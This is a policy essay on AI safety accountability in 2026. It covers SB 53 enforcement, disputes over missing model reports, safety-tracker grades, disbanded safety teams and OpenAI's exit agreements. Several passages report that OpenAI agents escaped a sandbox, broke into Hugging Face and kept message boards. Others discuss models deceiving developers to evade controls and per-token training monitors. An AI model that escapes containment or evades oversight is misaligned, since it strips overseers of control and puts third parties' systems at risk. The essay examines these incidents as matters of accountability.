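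The law still lets each developer set out in its own framework how it decides that a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. Developers also choose their own tests, so a company whose framework calls for few will have little to summarise. A company may also write a weaker framework for the state than for the public. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, reports that Anthropic did this shortly before SB 53 took effect, with a new compliance framework that was much thinner than its voluntary safety policy and attached no binding safeguards to its risk levels.

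A large developer that breaks the rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it. Gallagher compares this with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. A proportional fine for a person worth $100,000 would be 14 cents. A public finding that a company had broken the law might hurt it more than the fine, but someone first has to discover the violation. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

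California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California allows 15 days. A policy specialist at the think tank Pour Demain told Transformer that the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies publish model reports after deployment and requires only summaries of redacted safety frameworks to be public. A delay like Google's in 2025 could therefore be acceptable under the European code but illegal in California.

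### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 concerned a model that did have a system card. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company rated High for cyberattacks under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required OpenAI to add safeguards against misalignment, such as the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, the release would have violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

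OpenAI answered that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI explained this interpretation in the system card. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy.

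Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found no ambiguity in the documents. Gallagher reports that Adler and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with him. OpenAI also weakened its position by clarifying the rule in the same document that announced the release. It could have amended the framework beforehand, and SB 53 would have required it to publish the change with a justification within 30 days.

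The ambiguity would help OpenAI more against a charge of making misleading statements about its compliance than against a charge of failing to follow its framework. SB 53 makes an exception for misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but not for failing to follow a framework. If a court decided that the framework did require the safeguards, OpenAI's good faith would not by itself excuse their absence, although it might reduce the fine.

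OpenAI's conclusion about autonomy matters more for whether it avoided finding out about risks. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously. On OpenAI's reading, a finding of long-range autonomy would have required more safeguards, so the company benefited from the uncertainty. But it ran the tests it had, described their limits and said it was developing better ones. An accuser would need evidence that someone slowed work on the better tests or ignored their results.

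Anthropic has faced the same temptation. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design its safety policy, wrote that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities," because a dangerous result could have forced a costly slowdown. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but his account establishes a motive that outsiders could otherwise only guess at. If a dangerous test result can force a company to slow down, the company has a reason to prefer inconclusive results, and SB 53 strengthens that reason by making the rule binding.

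The attorney general's office would not tell Fortune whether it was investigating, and has not announced a lawsuit or fine over GPT-5.3-Codex. Its September subpoena to OpenAI concerned the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The department also says it is monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

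### Late and missing reports in 2026

A week after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Google updated Deep Think, a mode that gives Gemini more time to reason. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance." The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any. Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. It later said that it had also done further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the update was safe to launch.

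Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that the new Deep Think had been running on this model from the start. If so, Google's first answer was misleading, and users spent a week with a model whose safety results they could not read. By Google's account, those results existed, so the dispute is about openness unless someone shows that Google did the further evaluations only after the launch.

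xAI, by then doing business as SpaceXAI, repeated its earlier lapse under the new law. It launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, a release that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described as the company's smartest model yet. There was no model card at launch, according to *Model Drop*, a newsletter that reviews new models. The Midas Project argued that the company may have broken SB 53 by failing to publish a transparency report, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* relates. The company could hardly say that it was unaware of the duty. xAI (2025) had rewritten its framework in December to comply with SB 53, and a newer version took effect eight days before the launch.

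The card that SpaceXAI published later gives its primary purpose as detailing the model's capabilities so that customers know where it is most useful. The law, however, requires a summary of catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It is not publicly known whether xAI had done those assessments by 8 July. Missing tests are more plausible here than in any other case at a Western company, because the company had a legal duty to publish, had recently revised its rules to meet that duty, and could have satisfied the law with a few pages if it had finished results. Haste is another possible explanation, since xAI had also released Grok 4 before its report was ready.

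Chinese developers publish far fewer safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It found published safety results for 31 models, or 3.6 percent, and only nine had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

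These figures are weak evidence of how much testing took place, because the companies may have tested privately. When almost no company publishes reports, a missing report does little to show whether a developer was careful or careless. The count also averages about 95 models per company, so it must include many minor releases for which OpenAI would not have published a system card either. Counting only each company's most capable models would give a fairer comparison. Even so, outsiders have almost no evidence that these companies looked for dangers before launch, and several of the models are close enough to the frontier for that to matter.

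### The incidents that California did not hear about

SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. All but one of the listed kinds of incident involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. The other is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

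The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and happened during a test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it. That is probably right, but the exception for evaluations may be narrower than KQED suggests. ExploitGym measured hacking skill, and OpenAI did not intend it to provoke models into evading the company's controls. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the exception does not apply, but the state would still have to prove deception and an increase in catastrophic risk.

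An incident report would not have informed the public anyway, because the state keeps these reports confidential and exempts them from its public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of them that does not identify the companies. Large developers also send the office regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These rules could make it harder for a company to keep the government uninformed, but researchers and journalists would depend as much as before on what the company chooses to publish.

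Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. By September he was calling its failure to cover the break-in a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends that the state ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents and build the capacity to check what developers tell it.

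## How reliable are the groups that score developers' safety conduct?

Much of what the public knows about late and missing safety reports comes from small outside groups that track what developers promise and publish. Some of these groups turn their findings into grades, which news stories repeat. The grades mostly reflect how much a company discloses, and several of the graders also campaign for stricter AI laws.

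### What each tracker measures

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, publishes the broadest tracker, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff collect public documents and send each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then give letter grades in the domains they know, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades.

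No company scored above a C+, and the French company Mistral came last. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

The letter grades are less precise than they look because the institute appears to round averages down. Its results table gives OpenAI a C for an average of 2.28, just below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth, although the text of the same report calls it a C+. Rounding to the nearest grade would have raised Anthropic to a B- and xAI from an F to a D-.

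SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates only companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied SaferAI's 65 weighted criteria to twelve frameworks. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. A score of 0 percent means the framework does not mention a practice, and 100 percent means exemplary treatment, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said in 2025 that Google had scored poorly despite some good safety research because its policies contained few solid commitments. A SaferAI rating can therefore overstate or understate how much safety work a company does.

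Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures companies' openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which cover the data and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and its use and effects. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the team had rewritten the indicators and made several of them stricter. But some companies had also stopped disclosing facts that they used to publish.

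AI Lab Watch was the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who also ran AI Safety Claims, a site about companies' risk assessments. In June 2025, Stein-Perlman argued in *AI Lab Watch* that developers' evaluation reports mostly do not support their claims. That argument addresses whether a company investigated safety properly more directly than anything in the Stanford index. Both sites stopped updating in September 2025, so they cover none of the models or incidents of 2026.

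The Midas Project, the watchdog behind the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, mainly keeps records. Its Watchtower logs changes to companies' safety policies, and its Seoul Tracker records whether companies have kept the commitments they made at the Seoul summit. In June 2025, it and another advocacy group, the Tech Oversight Project, published the OpenAI Files, an archive of documents, press reports and former employees' statements about how OpenAI is run. The archive is useful for finding evidence, but the two groups were making a case against the company when they compiled it.

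| Developer | Future of Life Institute, overall (July 2026) | Future of Life Institute, risk assessment (July 2026) | SaferAI (July 2025) | Stanford (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | 35% | 46 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | 33% | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | 20% | 41 (Google) |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | 22% | 31 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | 18% | 14 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No framework to rate | 32 |

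SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, after several companies had rewritten their frameworks, so its 2025 figures are probably out of date.

### From a system card to a grade

One indicator in the AI Safety Index covers whether a company has run human uplift trials, which compare how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without a model's help. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 lists such trials among the company's usual methods, but says that Anthropic relied on red teaming, long tasks for agents and automated tests for this model. The institute's staff copied this into a grading sheet and added that Anthropic had run two uplift trials for the previous model, Opus 4.6. For OpenAI, they noted that the company had not mentioned a randomised trial since GPT-5's system card.

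Each reviewer read this indicator alongside five others and gave Anthropic a single risk assessment grade for all six. The grading guide describes a B as "robust assessments" with "limited external review," and a C as "partial assessments" with "little external input." A reviewer could reasonably choose a B if they thought the trials of Opus 4.6 were informative enough about its successor, or a C if they considered the missing trial a serious gap. The average was a C+, which makes up one sixth of Anthropic's overall score.

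Before any reviewer saw the sheet, the staff had also chosen to assess Opus 4.7 rather than the more capable Mythos Preview. The report's finding that no company ran uplift trials therefore applies only to the models the institute selected.

A single reviewer can change a company's overall letter grade. If seven people grade a domain and one of them raises OpenAI by a full letter, the domain average rises by 1/7 of a point and the overall score by 1/42, or about 0.024. That would be enough to lift OpenAI from a C to a C+, but it would barely change the gap between OpenAI and xAI. The large gaps in the Index therefore deserve more trust than the small ones. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

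The grade does not formally depend on why Anthropic skipped the trial. Anthropic may have thought a trial unnecessary because Opus 4.7 did worse than Mythos Preview on two biological design tasks, or it may have wanted to save time or feared the result. Comparing companies still helps establish whether an inquiry was possible. Anthropic had run such trials before, and an outside laboratory had run one that included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so another large developer could hardly claim that nobody knows how to run one.

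### Why do two trackers disagree about OpenAI?

The Future of Life Institute ranks OpenAI second of nine companies, ahead of Google DeepMind. Stanford ranks OpenAI fifth of the six companies its index has followed since 2023, behind Google. OpenAI scores only three points more than DeepSeek on Stanford's index, while the institute gives DeepSeek an F.

The two indices reward different kinds of disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave OpenAI no points for basic information about its model, such as its size and architecture. The institute's reviewers gave OpenAI credit for the breadth of its dangerous-capability tests and its use of outside testers. OpenAI and Anthropic are also the only companies in the institute's index that have published a whistleblowing policy. Both rankings can be right, because a company can disclose a lot about its safety tests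 and little about how it built the model.

The institute's grade for risk assessment is more relevant to an accusation of willful blindness than a measure of disclosure, because a company can keep a model's size secret and still test it thoroughly. The institute's overall grade is less useful because it also covers watermarking, user privacy and military contracts.

Agreement between trackers can also be misleading. SaferAI and the institute both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second for their safety frameworks, but the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on evidence SaferAI supplied, so their agreement counts for less than two independent judgements would. The institute also builds on AI Lab Watch's list of safety research.

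### How independent are the graders?

The Future of Life Institute says it wants the Index to create "reputational pressure" on companies. It also runs public campaigns about AI, and its president, Max Tegmark, blamed a lack of regulation for the poor grades in the previous edition, according to Fortune (2025). Low grades help the institute argue for new laws, which gives it a reason to grade strictly.

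Companies earn credit on two of the 37 indicators for cooperating or agreeing with the institute. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A developer could search diligently for dangers and still lose credit for opposing a ban. But both indicators belong to the information-sharing domain, so they cannot explain xAI's D- in risk assessment.

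One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, which lobbied for SB 53 and received a subpoena from OpenAI in 2025. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. A stricter rule would have kept her from grading OpenAI, although one reviewer can move the average only slightly. Donors seem to have had little influence on the results. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research in 2015, yet his company xAI received an F.

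Stanford's team has ties to the industry rather than to a campaign. Kevin Klyman, one of its lead authors, joined Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues state that they had finalized the scores by then and that another author reviewed his work.

Companies also affect their scores by declining to take part. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the institute's 2026 survey, though xAI had answered earlier ones. The share of companies that agreed to prepare a report for Stanford fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. Anthropic was among those that left the report to Stanford's researchers. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they wrote their own reports and engaged with the team, so a low score may partly reflect a company's refusal to participate.

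Answering the survey can expose a company to criticism. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished their work only after many OpenAI staff were already using the model. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it had commissioned no outside safety tests before release, and DeepSeek did not respond. Both received an F for risk assessment, but the evidence against Z.ai is much stronger because it is the company's own admission. A developer has good reason to ignore the survey if it has something to hide or if it distrusts an organisation campaigning against its plans.

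### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI used its lawsuit with Musk to demand documents from several groups that had criticised it. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received two subpoenas in early August, one addressed to Encode and one to him personally (Krietzberg, *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*, 2025). NBC News reported that at least seven nonprofits received subpoenas (*OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*, 2025). The groups called the demands too broad and said they looked like intimidation.

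Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was preserving evidence for the Musk case and looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. According to The Decoder, he said Encode had sided with Musk early on. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI lawyer, accused the critics of avoiding questions about who funds them.

This explanation fits some of the requests better than others. OpenAI had a reason to ask about Encode's funding because Encode was involved in the Musk dispute. But OpenAI also asked Encode for all its documents and communications about SB 53, a California safety law, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (2025). Lobbying for that law has no obvious connection to Musk's dispute with OpenAI.

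The explanation is weaker still for the Midas Project, which had to produce its communications with journalists and lawmakers. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the group had never spoken with Musk or taken his money, and would have told OpenAI so if asked. The group had also criticised xAI, which it would be unlikely to do if it were secretly working for Musk. Johnston added that insurers had refused to cover the group because of news reports about the dispute.

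Subpoenas of this kind are poor evidence that OpenAI avoided learning about dangers, because they sought information about critics, not models. They can still discourage safety inquiry by making it expensive for a small watchdog to publish its findings. No public document shows that OpenAI intended this, and the Midas Project still accused the company of breaking SB 53 a few months later.

### What does a low score prove?

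The Future of Life Institute concedes that it struggles to tell poor disclosure from poor practice, because companies control what they publish. It also has to assume that the companies' official reports are true. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use. A low score shows only that reviewers found little public evidence of good practice, or disapproved of what they found. Neither a low score nor a missing system card establishes that a company skipped a test.

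Trackers are more reliable when they compare a company's promises with what it later did. The institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development near a danger threshold. Anyone can check this by comparing the old and new policies, without relying on a grade. The Midas Project could also show that xAI missed its own deadline for a safety framework, but it had no access to the messages or meetings that might reveal what xAI's staff suspected about their models or why the company was late.

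## What was lost when safety teams were dissolved?

Trackers follow what companies publish, so they can easily miss internal changes, such as the closure of a team that looks for dangers. Between 2023 and 2026, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI broke up several such teams, and critics took each closure as a sign that the company cared less about what the team might find.

Closing a safety team is, by itself, weak evidence that a company is avoiding safety inquiry. Companies reorganise often, and the same people may go on doing the same work under a new manager. It matters more whether the company has stopped studying the question the team existed to answer. To check, one can identify that question, then find out who works on it now and whether they have the means to answer it. The best evidence that the work has continued is a later announcement by the company of a new and unwelcome answer to the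 same question.

| Team | Task | Closed | Where its people and work went | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Helping product teams apply the company's AI principles | March 2023 | Microsoft laid off the last members, about seven people | Product teams would do more of the work |
| Meta, Responsible AI | Finding harms such as bias in Meta's AI | November 2023 | Mostly to generative AI products, some to AI infrastructure | To bring staff closer to product development |
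| OpenAI, Superalignment | Learning to control AI more capable than people | May 2024 | Other research teams | To integrate the work into wider research |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | October 2024 | Several teams, including Mission Alignment | None in the memo to staff |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | February 2026 | Its seven members joined other teams | Routine reorganisation |
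| OpenAI, Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks | July 2026, according to the Financial Times | Senior staff, each responsible for one subject | OpenAI denies closing it |

### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020. The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had moved most of them elsewhere the previous October and had now laid off the rest. At the time of the October cut, John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice president, told the team that the company's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly.

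Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes rules for the whole company. Former members of the closed team said that product designers often did not know how to apply those rules, and that the team's job had been to show them. For instance, the team had warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from text, could imitate living artists, and had suggested blocking artists' names. Employees said Microsoft began trials without the block, while Microsoft said it had changed the tool in response to the memo.

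After the layoffs, asking what the rules meant for a product fell mainly to the people building it, who were under pressure to release it. Some may have asked just as carefully, but the question was easier to skip once it was nobody's main job. Montgomery's explanation points to haste rather than fear of what the team would find.

Meta kept more of its people. In November 2023 The Information reported that it had split up its Responsible AI team, formed in 2019, and moved most members to the group building generative AI products. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. Business Insider had earlier reported that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length before it could act. If so, Meta may have lost little by moving its members closer to the products. It is not publicly known whether they kept looking for bias in their new jobs.

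### Superalignment

In 2023 OpenAI replaced its trust and safety division with three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on the safe release of models, Preparedness assessed their dangers, and Superalignment studied how to control AI smarter than people, a problem it had given itself four years to solve.

The problem is that people may be unable to judge the work of a system much more capable than they are. For example, a person might not find a flaw that a superhuman system had hidden in a million lines of code. In December 2023 the team published an experiment that imitated this situation by training GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, roughly as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 often outperformed the weaker model, but did worse than when it was trained on correct answers.

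OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, the month its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. OpenAI had begun moving members to other projects weeks earlier, according to *OpenAI disbands team devoted to artificial intelligence risks*, an AFP report in Trends MENA, so the closure was not simply a response to the resignations. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) called the closure "very bad news" while OpenAI and its competitors were racing to build systems as capable and autonomous as possible.

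Alignment research continued at OpenAI, but with fewer people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left the company in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of about 30 staff who had worked on AGI safety remained by August. This is a critic's own count, and it covers more than one team. John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, left for Anthropic in August.

When the New Yorker asked in 2026 to speak with researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or permanent loss of control, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing," according to Tech Brew. One representative's confusion is only weak evidence that a large research staff had stopped studying the question altogether. OpenAI was by then investigating misaligned behaviour in its own models and had a head of alignment, Mia Glaese.

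Those investigations look for misconduct that people or other models can still recognise, but Superalignment's task was to prepare for a time when people no longer can. OpenAI probably did not abandon that problem, but it dissolved the team that had promised to solve it by a deadline.

### The promised fifth of computing power

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised that over the next four years it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to aligning superintelligent AI. Alignment research needs a lot of computing power because researchers have to train and test large models to see whether a method works.

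In May 2024 Fortune reported that Leike's team had never received its share of computing power and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. Leike wrote as he resigned that the team had struggled for computing power. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker's 2026 investigation put the team's actual share at about 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

How far this fell short depends on what OpenAI had promised. Suppose the company had 100 machines in July 2023. It could have kept the promise by reserving 20 of them for the team for all four years. A less generous interpretation is that the team would get one year's work from 20 machines, spread over four years, which is the same as five machines running continuously. If OpenAI's fleet then grew to 300 machines, 20 machines would be 6.7 percent of it and five would be 1.7 percent.

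A share of 1 to 2 percent could therefore be just enough to satisfy the less generous interpretation. But few people who heard OpenAI promise a fifth of its computing power would have understood it that way. Old machines also do less work than new ones.

In August 2024, after US senators had asked about OpenAI's earlier promise of computing power, Sam Altman said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. OpenAI had said in its original announcement that many teams would contribute, which gives this defense some support. But it had reserved the computing power for aligning superintelligence, while company-wide safety could include screening ChatGPT for abuse. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures showing whether it has met either commitment.

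If the reports are right, OpenAI's leaders underfunded research on an important question after publicly promising to fund it. Any processor they gave to Superalignment was unavailable for training or running a product. That competing need is enough to explain why they refused, so the refusals do not show that they feared the answer.

By 2026 OpenAI was willing to devote substantial computing power to a more immediate danger. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company now requires monitoring of every token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes, when it trains its most capable models with reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. This adds about 20 percent to the computing power required. OpenAI had not used this monitoring on the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist,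 Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. The 20 percent applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors, so it does not fulfil the company's 2023 promise.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team considered more than the safety of individual models. Its leader, Miles Brundage, defined readiness as the ability to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely and beneficially. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready, and that the world was not ready either.

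The newsletter Obsolete reproduced Brundage's farewell memo to colleagues. His team's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the rest joined various teams. He was arranging to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a new team under Joshua Achiam.

OpenAI also closed its mission alignment team, within about 16 months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's task as promoting OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own, more ambitious description, which was to make its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values." The team's seven members could hardly have done that for the whole company. Achiam became OpenAI's "chief futurist", then told colleagues in July 2026 that he was leaving.

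Of the questions these teams studied, the one OpenAI is most likely to have dropped is whether the company as a whole was ready for what it was building. The economic research still had an owner after 2024, but it is much less clear who took over this question. The projects that Brundage handed to Achiam lost their second team in February 2026, and five months later Achiam was leaving too.

Even so, there is little sign that OpenAI closed either team to avoid an answer. Brundage wrote that OpenAI's leaders would not find his verdict controversial, and that he had already told executives and the board about the gaps he saw. OpenAI also offered to support his research after he left, which a company that feared his conclusions would be unlikely to do. If its leaders accepted that the company was not ready and went ahead anyway, the stronger complaint is that they disregarded the answer. But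 Brundage's answer dates from 2024, and OpenAI has built far more capable models since.

### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. Maxwell Zeff of Wired reported that the safety teams would now report to Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that OpenAI was training models faster and had much shorter release cycles, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before." According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

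Wired published its report on 10 July, the day before OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face, so the merger cannot have been a reaction to the attack. The reported end of the Preparedness team came after OpenAI had disclosed the attack. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and assigned subjects such as biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the change as part of "streamlining" before a stock market listing. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Greg Brockman, the company's president, as saying it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development."

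OpenAI then denied disbanding the team. It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Engadget apologised for the first version of its story and wrote that the only change it knew of was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

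Neither side disputes that OpenAI has divided the work by subject, with Jain overseeing it as head of safety. The division was not entirely new. In April 2025, a spokesperson told the newsletter that published Brundage's memo that several teams already shared the preparedness work, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

OpenAI kept asking whether its models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gave the first warning about Astra roughly a week after the reported closure of the team. The restrictions that followed included OpenAI's first pause in AI development over safety, according to Fortune (2026). If OpenAI had broken up the team to avoid bad news, it probably would not have announced such news a week later.

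The three subjects also match the three abilities in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so someone is responsible for each. The remaining risk is that nobody will recognise a danger that does not clearly belong to one subject, such as the agents' misconduct before the Hugging Face attack.

In 2025, OpenAI put its Safety Advisory Group, under Sandhini Agarwal, in charge of all safety governance. The group is supposed to supply the overall view, but it does not run its own research programme. Agarwal left in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), which also cites a Wired report of a "messy reorganization" of the teams aligning OpenAI's most powerful models. Even if someone remains responsible for every safety question, people who are changing managers and duties may take longer to answer it.

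### Should safety staff work in a separate team?

Chen argued that integration gives safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Someone who works alongside a model's builders can notice a problem during training, when it is easier to fix, and knows which tests would be informative. A separate team may find out about a model only when it is nearly finished.

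The sycophancy failure of April 2025 supports the argument for embedding safety researchers in development teams, because a researcher on the team that updated GPT-4o might have insisted on a sycophancy test. Meta's experience also suggests that a separate safety team can spend much of its time persuading others to listen.

The case for a separate team rests partly on incentives. An embedded researcher who wants to delay a launch may have to convince a manager whose success depends on launching. Glaese is now responsible for both research and safety, so she may settle a conflict between them before anyone outside her organisation hears of it. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the board that investigated the accident recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for schedules or programme costs.

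A separate team can also connect observations that mean little on their own. For example, a team that had heard about the agents' message boards in both May and June 2026 would have been more likely to recognise the pattern. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was kept in silos, and said, "I could never really tell what we had promised."

Being separate did not protect Superalignment, though, because the company's leaders still decided how much computing power it received. The Preparedness team, which by all accounts still existed in June 2026, did not prevent the Hugging Face attack either. A separate team needs a budget that product leaders cannot take away, access to every group's incident reports, and the right to take objections to the board's safety committee. It can be small, and most testers could still work alongside the people building the models.

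OpenAI has since tried another way of getting an independent view. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which four outside organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The pilot's rules cover conversations with employees, disputes and publication. The assessors don't depend on an OpenAI manager for promotion, but they depend on OpenAI for access. They are also less likely than a permanent team to be there when an employee first notices something strange.

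## Did exit agreements keep former employees silent about safety?

Former members of a disbanded safety team are among the few people who can tell outsiders what it found. Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and told them they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused.

### How OpenAI's agreement worked

OpenAI's employees received much of their pay as units, which gave them a stake in OpenAI through a holding company. Under the holding company's agreement of 10 April 2023, published as Aestas, LLC (2023), a quarter of an employee's units normally vested after a year and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. Employees at technology companies usually think of vested equity as theirs to keep, like salary already paid.

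Under the holding company's agreement, the company would cancel all of a departing employee's units, even vested ones, unless the employee signed a general release of claims within 60 days. A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue, and many employers ask for one in return for severance pay. But this release had to be in a form "acceptable to the Company," so OpenAI could add other promises to it.

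In its exit papers, OpenAI (2024) repeated the 60-day condition in a short letter and then set out the release. Anyone who signed it promised not to make disparaging statements to any third party in a way likely to harm OpenAI's reputation. This promise had no end date. Signers also had to keep the terms secret "now and forever," except from a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family, and were liable if any of those people disclosed them.

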